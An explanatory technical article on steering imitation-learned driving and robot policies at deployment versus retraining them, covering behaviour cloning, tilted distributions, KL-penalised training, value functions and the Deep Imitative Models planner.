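# Steering a Policy Trained on Demonstrations Toward New Goals or Rewards at Deployment, Compared with Retraining It

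## What a policy learns from demonstrations, and where it can be directed

A policy is a rule that, given a situation, assigns a probability to each action or short plan that a machine might carry out next. In robotics and automated driving, the policy is usually a neural network, often obtained through imitation learning, in which people do the task, a computer records what they saw and did, and engineers train the network to reproduce the recorded behaviour. This way, nobody has to write down a formula for good driving, which is hard to do well. But a network trained only this way, called an imitative policy, does what its demonstrators tended to do and has no goal that a user could change.

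Someone who wants the policy to do something else can steer it or retrain it. Steering changes what the policy does at deployment without changing the network's weights (the numbers that training sets). Retraining changes the weights, through anything from a short extra training run to training again from scratch.

Suppose a car's policy is trained on hours of city driving, in which drivers at junctions turned left, went straight or turned right depending on where they were going. A passenger who wants to go left has no way to tell the policy. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) expected such a car to wander the streets. They trained networks on two hours of human driving in the simulator CARLA, then tested them on 50 trips of at least a kilometre each. In the town where the driving was recorded, plain imitation reached the destination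 on 20% of trips, while a network that also received turn commands, in both training and testing, reached it on 88%. The plain network could drive, but it reached the destination only when its turns happened to match the route.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction exercise. The data are pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, each an observation and the action that the demonstrator took on seeing it. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that bring the network's output $F(o_i;\theta)$ close to $a_i$ over the whole set:

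$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(F(o_i;\theta), a_i)$$

In the car that Codevilla and colleagues built, the observation is a camera image and the current speed, the action is a steering angle and an acceleration, and the loss $\ell$ is the sum of the squared errors in steering and acceleration. The loss has no term for reaching the destination, for other road users or for the passenger. If the demonstrators drove safely, the policy learns safe driving along with the rest of their behavior, but only to the extent that it imitates them accurately.

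In another version, the network outputs a probability for every action, and training raises the probability of the recorded ones. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that, with unlimited data, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrators' behaviour and the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

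### Why small errors grow

When a cloned driver drifts a little towards the kerb, it has few examples to go on because the demonstrators rarely drove that close. Its next output is therefore worse and takes the car further off course, a problem called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert meets, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps of its own driving. This is because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, with probability $\epsilon$ at each, and can lead to mistakes on every remaining step. For a drive of 1,000 steps with one error per 10,000 steps, the bound allows an average of 100 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect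 later steps.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, adds the answers to the data and trains again. It needs an expert available to answer and is itself a kind of retraining.

Later theory shows that error does not always grow quadratically with task length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which trains a policy to output probabilities, error need not grow with task length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies is not too complex. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as a robot's steering angles, the error of a smooth deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with task length,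 even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential growth.

There are practical ways around this problem. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that in stable systems it is enough to predict several actions at once and execute them without new observations. In less stable systems, adding noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough, because the data then include recoveries. In earlier work by Codevilla and colleagues, only 12 minutes of the two hours of demonstrations contained injected noise, but without those minutes success fell from 88% to 56% in the training town and from 64% to 22% in a town the network had never seen.

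Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or actions at deployment and those in the demonstrations. Even an unsteered policy can enter unfamiliar situations by accident, and steering adds to the risk because it may push the policy toward situations or actions that no demonstration covers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, warn that a person who simply overrides a robot's motion can cause the failures that the correction was meant to prevent.

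### Several right answers

Squared-error cloning relies on the observation determining the action. This is nearly true when the car is following a lane, but not at a junction, where the action also depends on the driver's destination, which the camera could not record. The same image is paired with a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another.

Datres and colleagues define such behaviour modes as separate clusters of demonstrated actions for a single observation, with a gap between the clusters. A network trained to give one answer and minimise its squared error does best by giving the average. If a full left turn is −1 and a full right turn is +1, and drivers at a T-junction went left and right equally often, the average is 0, which is straight into the wall opposite. If 60% went left, the average is −0.2, a slight left turn that still hits the wall. Sometimes the network instead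 settles on one of the modes or wavers between them. Dean Pomerleau saw the output of an early road-following network swing between the two branches of a fork.

Experiments confirm this averaging when the demonstrations contain distinct modes. In four simulated navigation tasks with known modes, Datres and colleagues found that regression (the single-answer approach) never succeeded. It also scored 0% when a surgical robot had to grasp tissue in one of two ways. The usual alternative in robotics is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and repeatedly removes noise from them until an action sequence is left. Different starting numbers can give different actions, so one network can produce both turns.

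A policy that has learned both turns at a junction does not necessarily drive well. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) trained policies on 34 CARLA routes with the planned route hidden. The policy trained by regression followed exactly the same path on every run. The plain diffusion policy varied its path, but at its best checkpoint it covered an average of 52 distance units, compared with 125 for regression. Adding a regression loss during training, while still generating actions by diffusion, raised the average to 305. The evidence that the varied paths included different turns comes from a few selected runs, so the experiment gives better evidence about how far the cars drove than about their choices at junctions.

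The success of diffusion policies on standard benchmarks does not seem to come from their ability to represent several modes. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with generative policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks and found that they performed about equally on most. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples should cause many failures if the samples fall into separate modes, but it lowered success on a block-pushing task only from 97% to 95%. Datres and colleagues explain this result by estimating that most of these benchmarks have barely more than one mode per situation.

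So a policy can finish its task without modelling a distribution, but it is harder to direct if it has settled on one behaviour. A policy that has settled on right turns may drive well, but it can't serve a passenger who wants to go left. Wang and colleagues found this problem in a simulated maze, where a user sketched a path and a program picked the closest of the policy's own proposals. One policy design they tested was ACT, which tends to end up with a single mode under its default training setting, according to Datres and colleagues. ACT's proposals offered no real choice, so the picked path was as far from the sketch as a random one.

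### Where to intervene

The passenger's wish can enter the system through the policy's input, the generation of a plan, the choice among finished plans, or the weights. Acting on any of the first three is steering. These three require quite different kinds of access, and steering during generation takes two forms.

| Place | At the junction | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The passenger presses "left", and the network reads the command along with the camera image | A command or goal input, built in during training |
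| Generation, by search | A planner looks for a path that ends in the left-hand road and that a demonstrator might well have driven | A computable probability for any plan, and in practice its gradient |
| Generation, by nudging | Each noise-removal step of a diffusion policy shifts the path a little to the left | The intermediate steps, and a goal or reward with a gradient |
| Choice | The policy proposes twenty paths, and a scoring rule picks one that goes left | Samples only, plus the scoring rule |
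| Weights | Engineers train the network further on left turns, or on a reward for arriving | The weights, new data or a reward, and perhaps the original demonstrations |

The input is the only steering method that someone has to plan for. Codevilla and colleagues provided for a handful of turn commands, and their car responds only to those. Builders can widen the vocabulary, but only before or during training. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) did so by attaching almost two million detailed commands to existing robot recordings.

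Search and nudging can handle goals that nobody foresaw. Both aim for a compromise between the demonstrators' habits and the new objective. This compromise is usually written as a tilted distribution, which reweights the policy's own probabilities towards plans with a high reward. Search needs a policy that can compute the probability of any path, including paths it would never propose. In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) had to choose a network that could do this, since many models that forecast paths cannot.

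Choosing among proposals has the fewest requirements and works with any policy that produces varied samples, but it takes more computing time. In the robot tests of *RoboIRS* (2026), generating and re-ranking a batch of candidates took about 1.07 seconds per decision, roughly eight times as long as the other methods. Those included the paper's own method, which acts at a different point in generation by altering the network's internal representations. Neither of these two approaches was clearly more successful. Re-ranking did better on 7 of 15 tasks, by 9.7 percentage points on average, and altering the representations did better on the other 8, by 22.7.

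Some methods don't fit into a single row. DSRL, as described in *VLS* (2026), adjusts the random numbers from which a diffusion policy starts. It treats the policy as a black box but has to learn from trial runs at deployment, so it falls somewhere between steering and training.

The usual argument for leaving the weights unchanged is that it saves resources. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) argues that retraining for every deployment takes data and computation, and loses the benefit of having one reusable policy. Wang (2025), in *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions*, describes the frozen policy as a fixed repertoire of skills from which users select. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) criticizes most steering methods for staying within the actions the policy already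 produces. If no demonstrator ever made a U-turn, for example, twenty proposals from the policy are unlikely to include one. Nudging is a partial exception. Wang and colleagues note that it can draw out behaviour the policy would not have produced unprompted, at the risk of producing plans unlike anything in the demonstrations.

### Flexibility, safety and predictability

One of three standards for comparing these methods is flexibility, the range of new objectives that a policy can meet after its original training. The command-driven car can take a turn on request. The planner that Rhinehart and colleagues built accepts a destination region, or a map of potholes that appeared after training. Flexibility must be measured by how often the policy achieves such objectives, because it can accept one and still fail to achieve it.

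Safety is measured by how often a policy causes harm while being directed. Driving studies count collisions and lane departures. Wang and colleagues measured the share of robot plans that respect physical constraints, and found that more plans violated those constraints as they steered harder toward the user's wish. Such counts mislead when the tasks differ. In the training town, Codevilla and colleagues' undirected car drove 5.76 km between infractions and their commanded car drove 2.34 km, but the undirected car was free to take the easier road at every junction. A fair comparison has both policies attempt the same trips.

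Predictability is how well someone can know a policy's behaviour in advance, which depends partly on whether the behaviour is repeatable. In Machado and Antonelo's experiment, a diffusion policy covered 4.5 distance units on one run and 365 on another from the same starting point, while the regression policy repeated itself exactly. A repeatable policy does not necessarily drive well, since even at its best checkpoint the regression policy averaged only 125 units, against 305 for the best method in the comparison. Predictability also depends on whether anyone can inspect a plan before the car follows it. The planner of Rhinehart and colleagues lays out the next four seconds of driving and scores separately how expert-like the path is and how well it meets the goal. The hardest part is knowing whether earlier tests still apply, because a new reward term or a new set of weights can produce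 driving that nobody has tested.

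## Combining the demonstrator's habits with a new goal or reward

Suppose that at one junction the base policy (the imitative policy before anyone directs it) turns left with probability 0.70, goes straight with 0.2499, turns right with 0.05 and mounts the kerb with 0.0001. The passenger wants to go right. Following the policy gets them there only one time in twenty, but taking just any path that ends in the right-hand road ignores what the policy learned about driving. Most steering methods combine the passenger's goal with the policy's driving habits using the same formula, which comes from Bayes' rule.

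### From Bayes' rule to a tilted distribution

Let $q(\text{plan})$ be the probability that the base policy gives to a plan. This is the imitation prior, and it measures how demonstrator-like the plan is. Let $p(\text{goal}\mid\text{plan})$ be the goal likelihood, a function that someone writes at deployment to score how well a plan meets the goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(\text{plan}\mid\text{goal}) = \frac{q(\text{plan})\;p(\text{goal}\mid\text{plan})}{p(\text{goal})} \;\propto\; q(\text{plan})\;p(\text{goal}\mid\text{plan})$$

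The denominator is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect how plans compare. Because the two terms multiply, a plan scores low if either is close to zero. Rhinehart and colleagues' planner searches for the plan with the highest product.

A goal likelihood can be strict or lenient. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) describes goals as probability distributions, such as a single point, a region where every position counts equally, or a bell curve around a target. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of one metre, the likelihood for a path that ends three metres from the target is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1%, of the likelihood for a path that ends on it.

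Many wishes are easier to write as a score than as a probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, converts one into the other with a yes-or-no variable that stands for "this step was optimal" and has probability $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the step's reward. Probabilities of separate steps multiply, so their rewards add up. A probability can't exceed 1, which seems to rule out positive rewards, but subtracting the same constant from every plan's reward leaves the final distribution unchanged. With $r$ now standing for a plan's total reward, the result is the tilted distribution:

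$$\pi^*(\text{plan}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(\text{plan})\,\exp\!\big(r(\text{plan})/\beta\big)$$

$Z$ is the sum of $q\exp(r/\beta)$ over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward steers more strongly when the temperature $\beta$ is lower.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, a right turn earns a reward of 3, and every other action earns 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, the weight of the right turn rises from 0.05 to 1.004. The other weights stay the same, and dividing each weight by the new total of 1.954 gives the middle column below.

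| Plan | Base policy | Reward of 3 for turning right | The same, plus a mistaken 10 for the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 35.8% | 16.8% |
| Straight | 24.99% | 12.8% | 6.0% |
| Right | 5% | 51.4% | 24.2% |
| Mounting the kerb | 0.01% | 0.005% | 53.0% |

Halving $\beta$ raises the probability of a right turn to 95.5%, and doubling it lowers the probability to 19%. A reward of 3 is therefore mild. It is equivalent to evidence that favours the right turn by 20 to 1, when the demonstrators favoured the left by 14 to 1.

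The last column shows the effect of a mistake in writing the reward, perhaps one that scores a path over the kerb and along the pavement as a fast way round the corner. The imitation prior, which reflects the demonstrators' habits, gives this path a probability of only 1 in 10,000, but a reward of 10 multiplies its weight by about 22,000. The prior can outweigh a small error in the reward, but not one this large.

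An action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because no multiplier can raise it. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, make this an explicit assumption, and Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, derive it for a steering method that alters a robot policy's internal representations. Many networks never output an exact zero, so the practical problem is very small probabilities. If the policy gives a U-turn one chance in a billion, a reward of only about 21 in the formula makes it as likely as all other actions combined, but a program that waits for the policy to propose a U-turn will need a billion proposals on average. Gökmen and colleagues found a version of this problem in robots, where nearly every random starting point led to the same reach for the wrong object, even when the policy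 was able to reach for the right one.

### Why retraining can have the same target

Retraining on a reward usually means reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives rewards and changes its weights to increase them. If the objective is expected reward alone, the best policy at the junction turns right every time, or mounts the kerb every time if the reward contains the mistake. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because the objective includes no term for preserving the model's original variety.

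The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{q}\right]$$

The tilted distribution is exactly the policy that maximises this objective. To see why, rearrange its definition to get $q = Z\,\pi^*\exp(-r/\beta)$ and put that into the penalty:

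$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\log Z$$

Subtracting this from the expected reward cancels the reward and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues derived this for language models, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this exact form. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the tilted form to information theory work from 1966 and 1975.

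At the junction, with a reward of 3 for turning right, the base policy scores 0.15, since it turns right one time in twenty and incurs no penalty. A policy that always turns right receives the full reward of 3 but incurs a penalty of $\log 20$, or about 2.996, so it scores 0.004. The tilted distribution scores 0.67. A car that always does what the passenger asked therefore scores slightly lower than one that ignores the request. The objective penalizes departures from habit even when the passenger wants them, so a passenger who needs to arrive has to set a larger reward or a lower temperature.

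The identity also puts imperfect methods on a common scale. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the score a method loses is $\beta$ times its divergence from the target, whether it uses training or sampling.

### Two routes and two bills

Korbak and colleagues match retraining and steering to two standard methods of Bayesian inference. Retraining corresponds to variational inference, which searches for the weights whose distribution comes closest to the target distribution. Steering corresponds to sampling, which produces individual plans as if they came from the target distribution. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial that draws many of its examples from protein design, describes the steering methods it reviews as different approximations to this same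 distribution.

The target is separate from the method, so the target may misstate what people want, or the method may fail to reach it. The mistaken kerb reward is a fault in the target, so perfect steering and perfect retraining would both mount the kerb 53% of the time. A rough approximation could happen to be safer. If a program picks the highest-scoring of twenty proposals from the base policy, those proposals would include a kerb-mounting path in only about one of every 500 decisions, because the base policy almost never proposes one.

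The two approaches also use compute at different times. Retraining takes a lot of compute before deployment, and generally has to be repeated for a new reward or temperature, but afterwards each action takes no more compute than before. Steering takes little or no preparation but needs extra compute at every decision. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which draws a plan from the base policy and keeps it with a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. With the reward of 3, it needs about ten proposals for each plan it keeps. Better methods need less compute. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports results similar to rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer calls to the original model.

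*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares steering with retraining, using language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Its method runs several attempts in parallel with a frozen model. Partway through, it drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, guided by a small separate network that predicts future reward. On SciWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks, a frozen three-billion-parameter model with 25 attempts per task beat published results for the same model trained with GRPO, a common KL-penalised method. With the much stronger GPT-5.1 as the frozen model, five attempts were enough to beat a GRPO-trained seven-billion-parameter model. The steering experiments ran on two desktop graphics cards, while GRPO needed eight data-centre ones.

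This is good evidence that sampling can match training, but it applies only partly to driving. The method kept the best-scoring attempt it ran, which is possible when a computer can simulate the task 25 times. A car gets one attempt at the junction, so it would have to run the others in a model of the road and would depend on that model being right. Hwang and colleagues also trained the reward-predicting network in advance, so the method still required some training before deployment.

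Because steering and retraining share a target, engineers can switch from one to the other. Uehara and colleagues describe training a model on the outputs of a steered one, which stores the effect of steering in the weights so that the steering doesn't have to be repeated at deployment.

### The most probable plan or a sample

A method can take the most probable plan from the tilted distribution or sample a plan from it. Levine equates taking the most probable plan with planning and distinguishes it from recovering a policy, which assigns a probability to every action.

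With the reward of 3, a planner that takes the most probable plan turns right every time, and a sampler turns right 51% of the time. With a reward of 2, the planner turns left every time, because the left turn has a weight of 0.70 and the right turn has 0.37, while the sampler turns right 28% of the time. The planner switches from left to right when the reward passes 2.64, the logarithm of 14, while the sampler turns right gradually more often as the reward rises.

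The planner's advantage for a passenger is that it is repeatable, whereas a sampler told to turn right might turn left on a third of trips. Its disadvantage is that a small change in the reward, or a small error in the prior, can completely change its behaviour with no warning in earlier tests. A sampler's uncertainty is visible in tests because it sometimes picks the runner-up plans.

In continuous spaces, the most probable plan can also be misleading. If 70% of the probability is spread over many slightly different left turns and 30% is concentrated in nearly identical right turns, the most probable plan may be a right turn. Korbak and colleagues mention a similar problem in language models, where the single most likely output is often poor and methods that use the whole distribution do better.

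Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where methods designed to sample earn more reward than methods designed to maximise it, even though both kinds of method have a perfect estimate of how partial outputs will turn out.

### Why each step needs a value

So far the plan has been a single choice, but many methods build it step by step. Tilting each step by its immediate reward is simple, but it fails when the reward comes later.

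Suppose the passenger's destination lies beyond a second junction. At the first one, the base policy turns left or right with equal probability. It then reaches the destination 90% of the time after a left turn, but only 10% of the time after a right turn. Arriving earns a reward of 3, and $\beta$ is again 1. Neither turn earns anything immediately, so tilting by immediate reward leaves the choice at 50–50. The correct tilt weights each turn by the average of $e^r$ over everything the base policy might do next. This average is 18.2 after a left turn and 2.9 after a right turn, so the car should turn left 86% of the time.

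Immediate rewards can also favor the worse action. If the right turn earns a reward of 1 for its smoother surface, a policy steered by immediate reward alone turns right 73% of the time. Including future rewards lowers this to 30%.

The quantity that looks ahead is called a value function. For a car whose next situation $s'$ follows with certainty from its present situation $s$ and its action $a$, the exact step-by-step rule is

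$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto q(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a q(a\mid s)\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

$Q$ is the value of an action and $V$ the value of a situation. Computing them means working backwards from the end of the trip. Levine calls these values "soft" because $V$ behaves like a blurred maximum over actions, and comes close to the true maximum when the rewards are large compared with the temperature. Levine warns that averaging $e^r$ in this way makes the car's value estimates too optimistic when luck, rather than the policy's own later choices, decides what happens next.

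Uehara and colleagues apply the same rule to each noise-removal step of a diffusion model. A half-finished plan has no meaningful reward, so each step needs a prediction of the finished plan's reward.

A good value function saves a lot of computation. For example, if a route has ten junctions and the policy takes the right road half the time at each, it takes 1,024 attempts on average to draw a whole route with no wrong turns. Using the value of each turn to choose the road reduces this to about two draws per junction, or twenty in total. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the saving can be exponential in the number of steps.

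Good value functions are hard to get, however. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) notes that the exact value function is usually unavailable, and that the estimates used in its place need not agree with each other from one step to the next. Some estimates don't help. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, Hwang and colleagues' smallest frozen model scored 0.296 when they kept the best of 15 unguided attempts. Guidance from an untrained language model that they asked to rate each situation left the score unchanged, while guidance from a trained value network raised it to 0.543.

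Even small errors in the value estimate can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a policy writes a string from the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely, and the goal is to avoid *c*. Exact steering would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the steered policy chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. After 400 letters, the string contains about 210 *a*'s, while exact steering would average 200. That shift is about as large as the ordinary random variation. After 10,000 letters, the shift is nearly five times as large as that variation, so the strings look quite different from those produced by exact steering.

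In their second example, the estimate is correct but arrives one step late, so step-by-step steering has no effect. They propose an algorithm that sometimes deletes recent steps and tries again, so that late information can correct earlier choices. A car can use this algorithm only while planning, because it can't undo a turn it has already made.

### Where the equivalence with retraining fails

Steering and retraining share a target on paper, and each can miss it in its own way.

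One cause is the retrained network's limited capacity. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the target distribution may be one that no setting of the network's weights can produce. If the network can give only one answer at the junction, KL-penalised training would settle on the right turn, which scores 0.004, against −0.36 for the left turn and −1.39 for going straight. A network trained on squared error might steer between the two turns into the wall, but KL-penalised training would avoid this because the penalty is severe for actions that the base policy almost never takes. However, the penalty does not directly discourage the network from dropping actions that the base policy did take. *ARMOR* (2026) observed this in language-model training, where the policy dropped valid ways of reasoning and its performance fell. So a retrained car may always turn right while a steered one turns right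 half the time, even though both have the same target distribution.

In practice, retraining and steering both only approximate their inference. Engineers normally stop retraining long before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with simply stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. At the same distance, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward measured in training, but no higher on what people actually wanted. The steering method of Hwang and colleagues reaches its target only with an unlimited number of attempts, and they mostly used 15. To make training easier, they also taught their value network to predict the ordinary average of future rewards instead of the average of their exponentials that the formula requires.

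The most serious failure for a directed car comes from distribution shift. The derivation assumes that $q$ is meaningful everywhere, but the network's probabilities may be useless in situations the demonstrators never encountered.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a particularly awkward form of this. They studied cloned policies that output a bell curve over actions, with a width that should reflect how unsure the policy is. Away from the demonstrations, the curve ought to widen. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, it narrowed almost to a point, so the policy was most confident where it knew least. The KL penalty contains the term

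$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the centre and width of the cloned policy's curve and $\mu$ is the centre of the new policy's. If the car needs to steer 0.2 units away from the cloned action and the width is 0.1, the term is 2, which a reward of 3 can outweigh. If the width shrinks to 0.01, the term is 200. The penalty then drags the policy back to the cloned action, however bad that action is in the new situation.

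Training against such policies was slow and unstable. Setting a minimum width prevents extremely large values, but the penalty still pulls towards poor actions. Rudner and colleagues got much better results by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their experiments used retraining, but steering multiplies by the same $q$, so a steered policy with the same false confidence should also be hard to correct where correction is most needed.

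Retraining has one advantage here if the policy practises while it learns, because its changing behaviour takes it into new situations where it receives rewards. A frozen policy gains no such experience, and the value function that guides it is often learned from the frozen policy's own runs, which rarely reach the situations that steering leads to. Hwang and colleagues suspect that a related lack of variety caused their one clear failure. GPT-5.1 was already good at TextCraft, scoring 0.889 when they kept the best of 15 unguided attempts, but its score fell to 0.790 with guidance. They suggest that its runs were too alike for the value network to learn which attempts to keep, so the method discarded some good ones.

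## Planning to a goal with Deep Imitative Models

Deep Imitative Models (Rhinehart et al., released 2018, ICLR 2020) score whole driving paths, so they don't need to estimate a value at every step. Their planner searches for a path that scores well on both the imitation prior and the goal likelihood.

Each path covers only a few seconds, so an ordinary route planner supplies a series of nearby targets for the rest of the trip. These targets take the place of a value function.

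### Learning how probable a path is

The network's inputs are the car's recent positions and a laser scan of its surroundings. The scan is a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, that records how many laser points fall above and below ground level. Given these inputs, written $\phi$, the network defines a probability density $q(s_{1:T}\mid\phi)$ over the car's next $T = 40$ positions. These positions cover four seconds in the dataset with traffic and eight seconds in the first experiments, which used empty roads.

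The network builds a path one position at a time:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (s_{t-1} - s_{t-2}) + m_t + \sigma_t z_t$$

The first two terms continue the car's motion at its current velocity. The network computes a correction $m_t$ and a spread $\sigma_t$ from the scene and the path so far, and $z_t$ is a pair of random numbers from a standard bell curve.

Suppose a car's last two positions on a straight road were 0 and 1 metres. At a constant speed, it would reach 2 metres next. If there is a corner ahead, the network might output a correction of −0.05 and a spread of 0.1. A random number of 0 would put the car at 1.95 metres, and a random number of 1 would put it at 2.05.

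The network samples each step from a single bell curve, but it can still represent several behaviour modes. A small early movement to the left changes every later correction, so the path can develop into a full left turn. When Rhinehart and colleagues sampled paths from their trained network at a junction, some went left and others went right.

The calculation also runs backwards. For any path, including one that the network would almost never generate, a program can work out which random numbers would have produced it. This gives the path's log density:

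$$\log q(s_{1:T}\mid\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \mathcal{N}(z_t; 0, I) - \log\lvert\det\sigma_t\rvert\Big]$$

The first term is low when a path requires improbable random numbers. The second term adjusts for the spread, since a narrow bell curve has a higher peak. In the example, stopping at 1.95 metres requires a random number of 0, and reaching 2.45 metres requires a 5. The longer step's log density is 12.5 lower, so it is about 270,000 times less probable.

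Training raises the log density of the recorded paths. This penalises a network heavily for missing a manoeuvre the expert made, but only lightly for generating one the expert would avoid. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore added a loss term that penalises the network's own samples when they enter places that a separate model rates as unlikely for the expert.

### Writing the goal

The planner maximises the logarithm of the product from Bayes' rule:

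$$\log q(s_{1:T}\mid\phi) + \log p(\text{goal}\mid s_{1:T},\phi)$$

If the goal is a single point $g$, such as a waypoint on the left-hand road, the usual choice is a bell curve around it:

$$\log p(\text{goal}\mid s_{1:T}) = -\frac{\lVert g - s_T\rVert^2}{2\epsilon} + \text{constant}$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the variance of this curve and sets the steering strength. A path that ends three metres from the waypoint loses 22.5 points if $\epsilon$ is 0.2 square metres, 4.5 points if it is 1 and 0.9 points if it is 5. A small tolerance lets the planner produce strange driving to reach the exact point, while a large one keeps the driving ordinary but may leave the car well short.

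Rhinehart and colleagues set the tolerance by trial and error. They divided it by five when the goal frequently had little effect on the plans, and multiplied it by five when the goal frequently outweighed the imitation prior. They repeated this search for each of three groups of experiments.

The planner accepts several other kinds of goal:

| Goal | What the user supplies | Goal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
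| Final point | One or more acceptable end points | 1 if the path ends on one of them, otherwise 0 |
| Line segment | A stretch of the route | 1 if the path ends on it, otherwise 0 |
| Region | A polygon on the map | 1 if the path ends inside it, otherwise 0 |
| Gaussian | A point and a tolerance | $\mathcal{N}(g; s_T, \epsilon I)$ |
| Gaussian sequence | The last few positions, in order | $\prod_k \mathcal{N}(g_k; s_k, \epsilon I)$ |
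| Gaussian mixture | Alternative points and a tolerance | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathcal{N}(g_k; s_T, \epsilon I)$ |
| Energy-based cost | A cost $c$ for every position | Proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\sum_t c(s_t)\big)$ |

A sequence of final positions also controls the car's speed on arrival through the spacing between positions. A user can combine a cost with any of the others by adding the logarithms.

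The strict goals in the first three rows look hard to optimise, because the score is flat everywhere except at the edge of the goal. However, once the first 39 positions are fixed, the last one follows a bell curve with centre $\mu_T$ and covariance $\Sigma_T$, so the planner can calculate the best permitted end point directly. For a region, this is $\mu_T$ itself if it lies inside, and otherwise the most probable point on the boundary. For a line segment from $a$ to $b$, it is

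$$s_T^* = a + \min\!\big(1,\max(0,u)\big)\,(b-a), \qquad u = \frac{(b-a)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(\mu_T-a)}{(b-a)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(b-a)}$$

If the segment is ten metres long and a round bell curve is centred four metres along it and one metre to the side, $u$ is 0.4, so the path ends four metres along the segment. The planner then has to search only the other 39 positions.

Strict goals need no tolerance, but they force every plan to end on the goal, however odd the path, so a low imitation prior is the only sign of a bad request. Because every plan must end at a permitted point, Rhinehart and colleagues added the car's current position to the set so that the car could stop.

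### From a goal to steering commands

The planner works inside a conventional driving system:

1. A route planner finds a route on the road map and places waypoints along it, at least 20 metres from the car.
2. The path planner draws 40 pairs of random numbers, and the network turns them into a path.
3. The planner calculates how a small change in each random number would affect the total score, moves all of them in the direction that raises it, and repeats this until the score stops improving.
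4. A simple feedback controller steers towards a point five metres along the finished path.
5. After a short stretch of driving, the car takes a new scan and plans again.

If $f(z)$ is the path that the network produces from random numbers $z$, each repetition of the third step is

$$z \leftarrow z + \nabla_z\Big[\log q(f(z)\mid\phi) + \log p(\text{goal}\mid f(z),\phi)\Big]$$

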